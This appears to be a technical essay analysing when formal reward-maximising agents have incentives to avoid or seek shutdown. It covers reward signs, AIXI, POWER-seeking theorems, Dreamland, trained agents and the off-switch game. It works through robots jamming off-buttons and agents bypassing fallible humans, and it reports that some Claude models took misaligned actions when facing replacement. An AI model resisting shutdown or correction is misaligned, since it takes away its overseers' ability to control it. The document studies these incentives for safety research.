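Subtracting a positive constant from every reward usually changes no decision. But if percepts end when the agent is turned off, the later steps have no rewards to change, so the subtraction lowers the value of staying active and leaves the value of being off unchanged.

Martin and colleagues prove a general version for an ideal agent that knows the true probabilities of its environment and maximises expected value exactly. They assume the agent always has at least one action with a nonzero value. If its rewards are never negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If its rewards are all negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

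The theorems cover only certain death, but an agent with positive rewards may still risk death. The agent that gets 0.3 per step would take a one-off reward of 1 followed by a 10% chance of death, because 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 3.43, which is more than the 3 it would get by staying safe.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard. An agent that preferred death would destroy itself as soon as it could, instead of improving itself until it was dangerous. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a risk, and that it would be hard to give it a fairly safe way to destroy itself. The agent would also fail the shutdown problem's requirement that it not provoke its own shutdown, since it might misbehave to make its operators press the button.

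Making the agent indifferent to shutdown is harder than choosing a sign. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) point out in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that if shutdown is worth 0, the agent gains by avoiding or seeking it unless its expected future reward is exactly 0. A designer could instead give the agent a reward of 0.3 per step while it is off, which makes being on and being off both worth 3. But if the agent then found a way to get 0.4 per step by working, staying on would be worth 4, and it would again have a reason to avoid shutdown.

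Leike and colleagues' own test environment gives shutdown a negative value instead of 0. A robot crosses a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point at every step, and a cell on its route interrupts it half the time. An interrupted robot has to stay where it is, still losing 1 point per step, until the run ends at step 100. If it is interrupted at step 10, it loses another 90 points and misses the 50 for the goal. If the interruption ended the run, the robot would miss only the 50.

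### The same zero in trained agents

An unstated zero also affects agents in ordinary machine learning. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied agents that learn to imitate an expert. A second network, the discriminator, rewards the agent for steps that resemble the expert's. Common versions of this method give no reward after a run ends, which implicitly values the final state at 0. Agents therefore gain by prolonging the run under one popular reward formula, which never gives negative rewards, and by ending it early under another, which gives only negative rewards.

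In one example, the expert reaches a goal in two moves. The discriminator gives a reward of about 0.3 for the first move, 0.48 for the second and almost nothing for going back. With a discount factor of 0.99, copying the expert is worth 0.77, while making the first move, going back, and then making both moves is worth 1.06. The agent therefore earns more by delaying the goal, although the reward is meant to teach it to imitate an expert who goes straight there.

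Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to learn a reward for the state after a run ends, as for any other state. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) objects that a run can end in several ways, only some of which complete the task. With a single reward for every ending, a robot that has finished its work would get the same reward as one that an operator has stopped halfway.

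Designers can cause the same problem when they add extra rewards to speed up learning. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus at every step can favour longer runs or delay their end. It contrasts such bonuses with a form that leaves the best policy unchanged:

extra reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

where Φ gives each state a number. This formula shows what was missing when we subtracted 1 from every reward. Let Φ be 10 while the agent is active and 0 once it is off. Each active step then adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, as before. But the step that switches the agent off adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. This one-off charge has the same value as losing 1 at every step forever, and without it the preference reverses.

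*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) isolated the effect using a simulated lunar lander that a supervisor could stop in an emergency. The researchers started with an already trained policy and gave no reward or penalty for being stopped, so further training should have left the policy unchanged. But when the learning algorithm treated each stop as the end of all reward, the lander learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate collapsed.

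They solved this by treating a stop as an interruption in the recorded data. The run still ends, but the algorithm adds the discounted value of the state that would have come next, as though the lander had kept going. Ordinary training can therefore produce shutdown avoidance without any penalty for shutdown, because the software assigns no value to what would follow a stop.

### Temporary shutdown

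Being switched off costs an agent less if it expects to be switched on again. Suppose it gets no reward while off and has a probability p of restarting at each step. If V is the value of being active, the value of being off satisfies

value off = γ × (p × V + (1 − p) × value off)

which gives

value off = V × γp / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, this is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82% of V. For the agent that receives 0.3 per step, being off is worth 2.45 and staying active is worth 3, so the incentive to stay active falls from 3 to 0.55.

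| Chance of restart at each step | Share of value kept, γ = 0.9 | Share of value kept, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 0.9% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 98% |
| 1 | 90% | 99% |

A more patient agent loses much more from permanent shutdown. If it loses 0.3 per step, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the total loss from 3 to 30. For a temporary shutdown with p = 0.5, the same change raises the loss only from 0.55 to 0.59, because the agent misses just two steps on average.

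These figures assume the agent restarts with the same abilities and goals. If its operators planned to change its goals, the restarted agent might achieve less by the original agent's standards. If a restart were worth only 1 by those standards, being off would be worth 0.82, and the incentive would rise to 2.18.

Under any test that covers all later steps, an agent that may restart is also not disabled, because its actions will matter again if it restarts. The calculation therefore has to assume what the agent will do after restarting, which here is to return to its best policy.

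Developers who retire a model must decide whether the retirement is permanent. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) lists shutdown avoidance among the risks of retiring models. In evaluations, some of the company's Claude models were motivated to take misaligned actions when they faced replacement by an updated version and had no other recourse. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes a commitment to preserve models' weights, the numbers they learn in training, and reports that the company retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026. Keeping the weights makes a restart possible, but how much that is worth to a reward-maximising agent depends on how likely and how soon the restart is. With a 0.1% chance of restart at each step and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the agent keeps less than 1% of the value of continuing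 to run. Nobody has shown that language models weigh their retirement in this way.

### Agents that don't compare runs of different lengths

Another approach doesn't assign a value to being off. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues on agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would rather collect three coins in five steps than two coins in five steps, but has no preference between a two-step run and a five-step run. Subtracting 1 from every reward can't reverse its preferences, because that lowers the total reward of all runs of the same length by the same amount.

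Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds, where pressing a button changed how long the run lasted. They scored each agent on how evenly it chose among the available lengths, and on how close its coin total came to the maximum possible for the length it chose. The agents came close to the best possible score on both.

Thorstad objects that this can waste a lot of value. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100. An ordinary agent would choose the long run and collect 100, while the neutral agent would choose each length half the time and collect 50.5 on average. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit, since the long run could offer any number of coins. The approach also needs a rule for when a run ends, so the modeller still has to define what counts as being off.

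### Missing probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. A program in AIXI's mixture may stop producing output because it is a poor model, even when the agent is in no danger. They propose interpreting the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next.

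On this reading, a semimeasure stands for a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. In the earlier example, "aisle clear" has a probability of at least 0.6 and "aisle blocked" at least 0.3, and the missing 0.1 could go to either or be split between them. Wyeth and Hutter calculate value with the Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest expected value in the set. If a clear aisle is worth 10 and a blocked one 2, the lowest value comes from assigning the missing 0.1 to "aisle blocked", which gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. If the missing 0.1 is instead the probability of death, and death is worth 0, the result is 6.6.

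The Choquet integral counts the rewards received before a history breaks off and assumes the worst possible continuation. If rewards are never negative and 0 is one of them, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for any finite set of such rewards, the Choquet integral gives the same value as the usual formula. The agent then behaves as if it might die, whichever reading the modeller chooses.

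The readings give different values when the lowest possible reward isn't 0. The storeroom robot's lowest reward is 1, so with γ = ½ the worst continuation is worth 2. Its incentive to avoid a break in its history is 14 if it assumes the worst and 16 if the break means death. For the agent with 0.3 per step, suppose possible rewards run from 0 to 1. If that agent assumes the worst, subtracting 1 from every reward makes the worst continuation worth −10, so staying active is still better by 3. The preference then no longer reverses, so the safeguard that Martin and colleagues suggested would not work.

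Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which the choice of reading can change what the agent does. At each step, a safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but half the time the percept never arrives and the history breaks off. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ, starting from t = 1.

| How the agent treats missing probability | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
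| As death, with no reward afterwards | 1 | 2/3 |
| As ignorance, with the worst reward afterwards | 1 | 4/3 |
| By spreading it over the percepts that have predictions | 1 | 2 |

The second row gives 4/3 because the agent assumes it will receive at least 1 at every step, which is worth 1 in total. The risky action adds another 1 at step t only if the history has lasted that long, which has probability 2⁻ᵗ, and these additions sum to ¼ + 1/16 + … = 1/3. An agent that interprets the gap as death therefore prefers the safe action, while one that interprets it as ignorance prefers the risky one.

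The last row uses Solomonoff normalisation, which rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, removing any possibility of an end. Wyeth and Hutter mention it as an alternative because they acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

The Choquet approach can only express utility functions that give a broken-off history the same value as its worst continuation. The usual sum of rewards doesn't do this if some rewards are negative, because stopping adds 0 and some continuations add less. The approach therefore can't describe the death-seeking agent in Martin and colleagues' theorem, or, in general, an agent whose utility after shutdown depends on the outside world. Wyeth and Hutter also define a broader version of AIXI that can describe both agents, in which the designer assigns a utility to every finite history.

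In return, the Choquet approach makes values easier to compute. Under suitable conditions, a program can approximate them from below, with estimates that rise towards the right answer. This is not generally possible for the usual sum when rewards can be negative. The advantage is mostly theoretical, since Wyeth and Hutter note that it doesn't directly improve on known ways of approximating AIXI.

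### Why AIXI comes to expect survival

An agent's response to shutdown also depends on how likely it thinks shutdown is. AIXI has to estimate this probability because it doesn't know which environment it is in. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the probability of death approaches zero over time, even in an environment where the true probability stays above zero.

For every dangerous environment, AIXI also considers a safe twin, which produces the same percepts in the same proportions but has no missing probability. Suppose the dangerous environment has a 10% chance of death at every step, and, counting only these two environments, AIXI starts with 50% belief in each. Every step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous environment by 0.9. After 20 steps, the odds are about 0.12 to 1, and AIXI's belief in the dangerous environment has fallen to 11%. The only event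 that would favour the dangerous environment is death, which the agent can't observe.

A belief like this can change behaviour without changing the value of being off. In the jamming example, the robot gives up 1 to prevent a press that would make it lose 16. When it expects a press with probability ½, jamming prevents an expected loss of 8. If surviving had lowered its estimate to 5%, the expected loss would be only 0.8, less than the 1 it gives up by jamming, so the robot would leave the button alone. The same overconfidence would also make it careless about real dangers.

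The result applies only to the actions AIXI takes. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can stay where it is or jump off a cliff. The agent never jumps, so it gets no evidence about what a jump would do. It learns that it will live forever, but may still believe that a jump would kill it.

The result also describes the long run, which few agents in real danger reach. With a 10% risk at every step, only about one in 200 survives 50 steps. The proof that the estimate goes to zero relies on AIXI's particular starting beliefs. For other agents that average over environments, Martin and colleagues prove only that the agent's belief in the safe twin never falls relative to its belief in the dangerous environment, provided it considers both. No computer can run AIXI, and they caution that agents people can build may behave differently. The argument also fails for temporary shutdowns,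 because a robot that restarts can tell from its clock that it was off and can learn how often this happens.

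## See how the shape of the disabled state drives option-counting arguments

The calculations so far assumed a known reward. We may not know what a future system will value, so many arguments that AI would resist shutdown are based on counting goals instead. If staying active is the better choice under most goals, an agent with an unknown goal probably has a reason to stay active. Turner and colleagues turned this idea into theorems about MDPs. The number of goals that favour staying active depends on how many different states the agent can settle into, and therefore on how the modeller represents the disabled state.

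### Visit distributions and POWER

Turner and colleagues first describe what an agent can do without mentioning rewards. Each policy produces a visit distribution, which lists how much time the agent will spend in each state, with later visits discounted:

visits to state x = expected total of γᵗ over all steps t at which the agent is in x

With γ = ½, a WORKING robot that starts in arrangement 1 and stays there makes 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 discounted visits to it. If the robot instead moves to arrangement 4 after the first step and stays there, it makes 1 discounted visit to each of arrangements 1 and 4. A policy's value is the sum of each state's discounted visits times its reward. A FROZEN robot makes 2 discounted visits to its only state under every policy, so it has only one visit distribution.

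Their measure of control, which they write as POWER, averages the best achievable value over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions R of [best value from s under R − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front converts a discounted total into an amount per step.

Suppose every state has an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1. A FROZEN robot then has a POWER of ½, because it gets the same random reward at every later step, and that reward averages ½. An UNPLUGGED robot also has a POWER of ½, because each state it passes through has an average reward of ½. An agent that loses all influence therefore has a POWER equal to the average reward, not zero.

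A working robot can also have a POWER of ½ if it doesn't know how to use its abilities. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would pick the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say the buyer has the power to win. They therefore define a second version of POWER, which uses the policy the agent would actually follow for each reward function. A working robot that doesn't know what its commands do must behave the same way whatever the rewards are, so this version gives it ½.

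### When one set of options contains a copy of another

One set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every member of the smaller set into a member of the larger. For example, swapping the FROZEN state with a WORKING robot's arrangement 1 turns the FROZEN robot's 2 visits into 2 visits to arrangement 1. A WORKING robot can make those visits by staying put, so WORKING contains a copy of FROZEN. SEALED contains a copy of WORKING because we can swap the four crate arrangements with four of the eight memory settings, and the robot moves freely among its states in both conditions.

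To see why the larger set is usually worth more, suppose a reward function makes WORKING worth more than SEALED. Swapping the rewards within each of the four pairs makes SEALED worth at least as much as WORKING was before, and WORKING worth at most as much as SEALED was before, so SEALED is now worth more. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each one that makes WORKING worth more has its own counterpart that makes SEALED worth more.

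Here, "most" means that if a reward function's rewards are permuted among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the permuted versions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. Turner and colleagues prove this for POWER and, with extra conditions on how the options overlap, for which action is optimal. The result holds for any starting reward function, but it gives every permutation equal weight.

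The argument about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Only where such an agent ends up matters, because rewards along the way make no difference to the average. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any one state in which the agent could stay forever, it does at least as well by ending up elsewhere under most permutations of its reward function. This applies both to a robot that is off and to one idling in the middle of a room, though the idling robot may still pass through that spot on its way elsewhere. Shutdown is different only because models often represent it as an inescapable terminal state like FROZEN, so an agent must never enter it if it is to end up elsewhere.

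### Three conditions and thirteen states

Suppose the storeroom robot must make one permanent choice among FROZEN, WORKING and SEALED. Rewards now belong to whole states instead of crate arrangements, so arrangement 1 can have different rewards when the robot is frozen and when it is working, and each memory setting of a sealed robot has its own reward. That makes 1 + 4 + 8 = 13 states, each with a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

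A very patient robot, with γ close to 1, picks the condition that contains the best of the 13 states, then goes to that state and stays. Each state is equally likely to be the best. The POWER of a condition with n states is the average of its highest reward, which is n/(n + 1) because the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

| Condition | States | Chance that it is best | POWER | Average gain per step from WORKING instead |
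|---|---|---|---|---|
| FROZEN | 1 | 1/13, or 8% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| WORKING | 4 | 4/13, or 31% | 0.8 | 0 |
| SEALED | 8 | 8/13, or 62% | 0.89 | −0.09 |

The last column is the shutdown-avoidance incentive per step, averaged over reward functions. The robot can't touch a crate in FROZEN or SEALED, but on average it has a reason to avoid FROZEN and to seek SEALED.

The chances don't depend on the uniform distribution. If we assign any 13 different rewards to the states in every possible order, FROZEN gets the highest in 1/13 of the cases. The chances change with the robot's patience, however. If each condition has a fixed entry state and γ is close to 0, only the rewards of the three entry states matter, and each condition is best with probability 1/3.

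Two options can have equal POWER but different chances of being best. If we add UNPLUGGED as a fourth option, with four new states of its own, it is best only about 0.4% of the time, compared with 7.7% for FROZEN. A patient UNPLUGGED robot gets the average of four rewards, which rarely exceeds the highest of 13 others. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the action that leads to less POWER (2/3 rather than 3/4) is best with probability 2/3.

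The theorem can't rank FROZEN against UNPLUGGED, because neither contains a copy of the other. Together they have five states. If one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, UNPLUGGED is better in four of the five permutations, since its cycle probably includes the good state. If one state has a reward of 0 and the rest have 1, FROZEN is better in four of the five, since it probably avoids the bad state. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves more generally that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose, unless we know more about how its goals arise.

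### Dreamland

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) uses the theorem to reach the opposite conclusion about shutdown. In an environment from Turner and colleagues, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network in which every state leads to every other in one step and none leads out. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of what the agent can do in either room, so entering Dreamland is the better choice under most permutations.

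In the storeroom example, SEALED corresponds to Dreamland. If the robot chooses only between WORKING and a SEALED condition with n memory settings, SEALED is best with probability n/(n + 4). This probability is 2/3 for eight settings and 99% for 396.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for anyone who relies on the theorem. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then shutdown avoidance isn't a lasting threat, because designers can offer agents a Dreamland and teach them about it. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would notice how alike the states in Dreamland are and value them alike. Thorstad finds this reply reasonable, but making it means giving up the counting argument. If a large network of internal states is no more attractive than one shutdown state, then the fact that shutdown is a single state is little evidence about whether agents will avoid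 it.

It is harder to accept that agents would enter Dreamland once we notice that SEALED is the most likely outcome only when the active robot lacks the same internal states. Real robots have memory while they work. If a WORKING robot could also choose among the eight memory settings, it would have 4 × 8 = 32 states, and the chances would be 1/41 for FROZEN, 32/41 for WORKING and 8/41 for SEALED. A designer could give the sealed robot more memory than it has when active, but an active agent might be able to acquire more memory too. This weakens Dreamland as a practical remedy, but it doesn't help the counting argument, whose conclusion has again changed with the description of the robot.

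### Whether permuted rewards matter

Thorstad also objects to permuting rewards at all. In his example, an agent assigns a reward of 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of two states in the left-hand room, and 1 to each of two states in the right-hand room, so it shuts down. Swapping the 3 with a 1 would send it to the right, and swapping it with a 2 would send it to the left. But the possibility of these other arrangements doesn't change what the agent does, because it acts on the rewards it has.

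The permutations would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad doubts this for agents that learn values from reasonably good training. He compares them to a person who assigns 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her, and who could hardly have ended up with the two numbers swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the options produces many more permutations that favour crime, but makes crime hardly any more likely.

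The storeroom robot's original rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 8 for the four WORKING states, and 1 for FROZEN and all eight SEALED states, because the crates stay in arrangement 1. With these rewards, WORKING is best. In 8/13 of the permuted versions, the reward of 8 goes to one of the SEALED memory settings, so the robot seals itself off for good. Someone trying to build a crate-stacking robot would be unlikely to give it that goal through a small mistake, but the theorem gives that goal the same weight as a mix-up between two crate arrangements.

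Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that finding one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard.

### Retargeting a system to other tasks

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, offer a way to connect the permutations to something developers do. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. They call the procedure retargetable if we can permute every setting that leads to outcome set A into n different settings that lead to outcome set B, without ever producing the same setting twice. They prove that, for such a procedure, at least n times as many permuted settings favour B as favour A.

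Their example is a simplified Pac-Man game with three endings: dying, reaching a cherry and reaching an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Dying is the best ending in two of them, and reaching one of the fruits is best in the other four.

The procedure may choose at random or learn by trial and error, and it doesn't have to find optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game that is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. DQN, an older algorithm, doesn't learn to leave the first room under any of the reward functions they consider, so switching between those functions can't redirect it. Go-Explore, which explores much better, is probably far easier to redirect, for instance by swapping the key's reward with the sword's. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more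 retargetable, since such methods are useful because they can train agents for many different tasks.

This partly answers Thorstad, because the permuted rewards now represent other tasks that developers could assign. But the result still depends on what the settings cover, as another of Turner and Tadepalli's examples shows. The player in *Montezuma's Revenge* starts with five possible actions. If we permute rewards among actions, four times as many settings favour one of the other actions as favour climbing down. Turner and Tadepalli then suppose that every action except climbing down is fatal. Most settings lead to the player's death if we count by actions, but most reward functions favour survival if we count by later outcomes. They consider retargeting over outcomes both more useful and more worrying.

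The same choice determines whether Dreamland is attractive in the storeroom. If reward depends only on the crate arrangement, the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 8 can be assigned in 24 ways. WORKING is strictly better than FROZEN and SEALED in 18 of them. In the other six, arrangement 1 has the reward of 8 and all three conditions are equally good. No assignment makes SEALED better than the other two, because changing the memory never changes the crates.

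### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for training. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal, and they assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any of them. Training restricts the rewards of states the agent visited, but permuting a function's rewards for unvisited states leaves it in the set.

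The agent then faces a new situation in which one action shuts it down and none of the states it can reach appeared in training. Suppose n of the reachable states are recurrent, meaning that some policy keeps returning to them. If γ is high enough, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of any of these n states turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that doesn't. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 80% when there are four recurrent states.

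In their model, the agent visits the shutdown state once and collects its reward once, whereas a state like FROZEN gives its reward at every step. Rewards are never negative. This difference matters even when the agent has only one alternative to shutdown. Suppose the alternative is a state where the agent can stay forever, both rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9. If shutdown gives its reward at every step, it is the better choice half the time. If it gives its reward only once, that reward must be more than ten times the alternative's for shutdown to be better, which happens 5% of the time. Most of the avoidance in this case comes from the end of reward, and none of it comes from having more options.

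In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad rejects the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. He imagines an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes and then finds an unattended albino snake. Under the assumption, the agent is at least as likely to learn a goal that favours theft as one that favours walking away. He argues that current models don't learn this way, because they pick up general features such as theft and apply them to new cases. An agent could likewise learn from other situations that it should honour shutdown requests.

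Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among the simplifying assumptions they want later work to relax. Their main illustration is a game called CoinRun, in which an agent trained on levels with a coin at the far end learned to run to the end and ignored the coin when researchers moved it. Training can therefore leave an agent with an unintended goal, but the goal this agent learned was a simple feature of the training levels, nothing like a random assignment of rewards to unvisited states. Counting plausible features might give a very different result from counting permutations, and nobody has shown that it would give n/(n + 1).

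### An argument that needs no permutations

Tarsney's paper contains a more robust argument, which compares the outcomes themselves. An active agent can choose to do nothing. If doing nothing leads to the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, as being destroyed, then staying active is at least as good as destruction under every utility function. The argument therefore works without swapping rewards between unrelated states. If staying active also offers something more, an agent with random goals is strictly more likely to choose it than destruction.

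The argument works for the storeroom if rewards depend only on the crates. A WORKING robot can imitate a FROZEN one by leaving the crates in arrangement 1. With independent uniform rewards for the four arrangements, a patient robot does strictly better in WORKING than in FROZEN with probability ¾, and equally well with probability ¼. SEALED gives the same result as FROZEN, however many memory settings it has.

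Tarsney says that the comparison takes "a modicum of idealization". It fails if people respond to a shutdown differently than they would to an idle machine, for example by installing a replacement that can do things the old one couldn't. We also can't use it to work out how much the agent gains by staying active, and so whether jamming a button would be worthwhile. Tarsney uses random goals to represent an observer's ignorance of what the agent wants, and doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals.

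### Which differences count as different states

Turner and colleagues' theorem holds for any list of states the modeller supplies. The lists below all describe the same storeroom, where a patient robot chooses once and each state has an independent random reward.

| How the modeller divides the conditions | FROZEN is best | WORKING is best | SEALED is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every arrangement and every memory setting is a state | 1/13 | 4/13 | 8/13 |
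| The robot can also choose which of the four arrangements to freeze in | 4/16 | 4/16 | 8/16 |
| All eight memory settings count as one state | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 |

Dividing FROZEN into four states, one for each arrangement, makes FROZEN as likely to be best as WORKING. FROZEN's POWER stays at 0.5, because a robot frozen in one arrangement can't reach the other three. Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man model allows this kind of division, since its "game over" state shows the final configuration of the game. An agent could then want to die at one particular moment, so Turner and colleagues conclude only that most agents would avoid dying immediately.

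A modeller could try to settle the matter by merging similar states. Gunter and colleagues compare MDPs using a bisimulation metric, under which two states are close if they give similar rewards and lead to similar futures. Splitting one state into two that behave almost identically is a small change under this metric. If the robot's rewards depend only on the crates, all eight SEALED states and the FROZEN state are equivalent, and Dreamland shrinks to a single state.

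But this test uses the rewards, and the counting argument was supposed to work without knowing them. The modeller therefore has to decide in advance which differences the robot could care about. If its goals could concern its own memory, the eight settings count as eight options, and SEALED may be a good outcome for it. If its goals concern only the crates, SEALED is no better for it than FROZEN.

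Developers mostly train agents on tasks with results outside the agent, so counting external outcomes is probably the better guide to the agents' goals. That count favours staying active whenever an idle agent could reproduce what happens after shutdown, no matter how many internal states a designer adds to the disabled condition.

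## Compare shutdown with what happens in the world without the agent

If a robot's goal concerns only crates, being disabled is a loss only if the crates end up worse without the robot. The value of being disabled therefore equals the value of the default outcome, which is whatever happens in the world afterwards. When we know both the goal and the default outcome, we can calculate the shutdown incentive instead of counting goals.

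### An active agent can often imitate its own absence

Tarsney's comparison of idleness with destruction extends to any default outcome that some policy of the active agent can reproduce with the same probabilities. If the agent's utility depends only on the outside world, then

best value if active ≥ value of the imitating policy = value of being disabled

so the shutdown-avoidance incentive can't be negative. Shutdown is strictly better only if it leads somewhere that no policy of the active agent could lead. This holds for every discount factor.

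Besides imitating FROZEN and SEALED, a WORKING robot can imitate UNPLUGGED by issuing commands 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn. With the original rewards and γ = ½, the incentive to avoid FROZEN or SEALED is still 14. The first cycle of UNPLUGGED is worth 1 + 1 + ¾ + 1 = 3.75. Each later cycle counts one sixteenth as much as the one before, so the total is 4 and the incentive to avoid UNPLUGGED is 12.

Imitation may be slightly imperfect, because an idle machine still gives off heat. In that case, the total variation distance bound limits how much better shutdown can be.

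The inequality applies to the agent's best policy, so it doesn't cover an agent that plans badly. If a faulty planner always kept the crates in arrangement 1, the robot would get 2 by working and 4 by being unplugged.

### The same average loss can come from different defaults

The very patient robot from the earlier example has four arrangements, whose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. It averages 0.8 per step while active and 0.5 once it is frozen, sealed or unplugged.

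The last row of the table adds a default that the robot can't imitate. After a shutdown, the operators put the crates into a fifth arrangement with its own random reward.

| Default outcome | Staying active is strictly better | Shutdown is strictly better | Average loss per step from shutdown | Loss is above 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FROZEN or SEALED | 3/4 | 0 | 0.3 | 65% |
| UNPLUGGED | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 97% |
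| Fifth arrangement | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0.3 | 70% |

Shutdown under FROZEN or SEALED loses nothing when arrangement 1 happens to be the best. Under UNPLUGGED it always loses something, because the mean of four different rewards is below the highest. The average loss is 0.3 in every row, but the robot's behaviour differs. If jamming the shutdown button reduced the reward by 0.1 per step, the robot would jam it under 97% of goals to avoid UNPLUGGED, but under 65% to avoid FROZEN.

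The fifth arrangement can also give a robot with fixed rewards a reason to seek shutdown, even if no designer adds a bonus for being off. If that arrangement is worth 10 per step and γ = ½, being disabled is worth 20 and the incentive is 16 − 20 = −4. The robot loses this reason if it can get the operators to make the fifth arrangement while it is still running, because it can then get 20 as well.

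### The off-switch game

In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse, the robot tries to maximise the human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. As before, it can act at once, switch itself off or leave the decision to the human.

Suppose the action is worth +10 or −6 to the human, with equal chance, and being off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2 on average. A human who knows the true value will allow the action when it is worth 10 and veto it when it is worth −6, so letting the human decide is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The robot therefore does best by letting the human decide whether to switch it off.

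Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the robot's incentive as

Δ = value of letting the human decide − value of the better of the other two options

which is 5 − 2 = 3 here. Its sign is opposite to that of the shutdown-avoidance incentive: a positive Δ is a reason to allow shutdown. The two also compare different things, so both can be positive at once. This robot would rather act than be off, by 2 − 0 = 2, and it still gains by letting the human choose, because the human will switch it off only when that is an improvement.

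The gain from waiting depends on how the human's choice is linked to the value of the action. If a coin toss decided whether to switch the robot off, waiting would be worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, and the robot would do better to act, which is worth 2.

Real people fall somewhere between the informed human and the coin. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a formula for any pattern of errors. They treat a human who errs as a rational player whose utility function sometimes has the opposite sign. Letting the human decide is then worth

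P(action is good) × P(human allows it, if good) × average gain + P(action is bad) × P(human allows it, if bad) × average loss

where the loss is a negative number. (One term in the printed theorem has the probability that the human is right where the proof correctly has the probability of an error.) If the human errs with probability e in both cases, this comes to ½ × (1 − e) × 10 + ½ × e × (−6) = 5 − 8e. Acting at once is worth 2, so deferring stops paying when e exceeds 3/8.

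Vetoing good actions can make deferring worse for the robot than not deferring, while allowing bad ones can at most leave the robot indifferent. If the human blocks every bad action, deferring remains worthwhile until they veto more than 60% of the good ones. The robot also benefits from deferring to a human who never vetoes a good action, unless that human allows every bad one.

A robot that is sure of the action's value has nothing to learn from the human. If it knows the action is worth 10, any chance of a mistaken veto makes deferring worse than acting. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off-switch. Designers can't solve this by making robots as uncertain as possible, because a robot with more doubt than its evidence warrants is less useful.

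### Other values for "off"

The game sets the value of being off to 0 by convention. Suppose instead that being off is worth D, and that the human knows this and compares the action's value with D.

| Value of being off, D | Act at once | Let an informed human decide | Δ | Deferring stops paying when errors exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| −4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3/8 |
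| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 12 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Deferring to an informed human is never worse than the alternatives, whatever D is, because the human always picks the better of the action and being off. But the strength of the incentive to defer, and how much human error it can tolerate, both depend on D. When being off is worth −8 or 12, the right choice is the same whichever value the action has, so the agent gains nothing by deferring, and any chance of human error is a reason to bypass the human.

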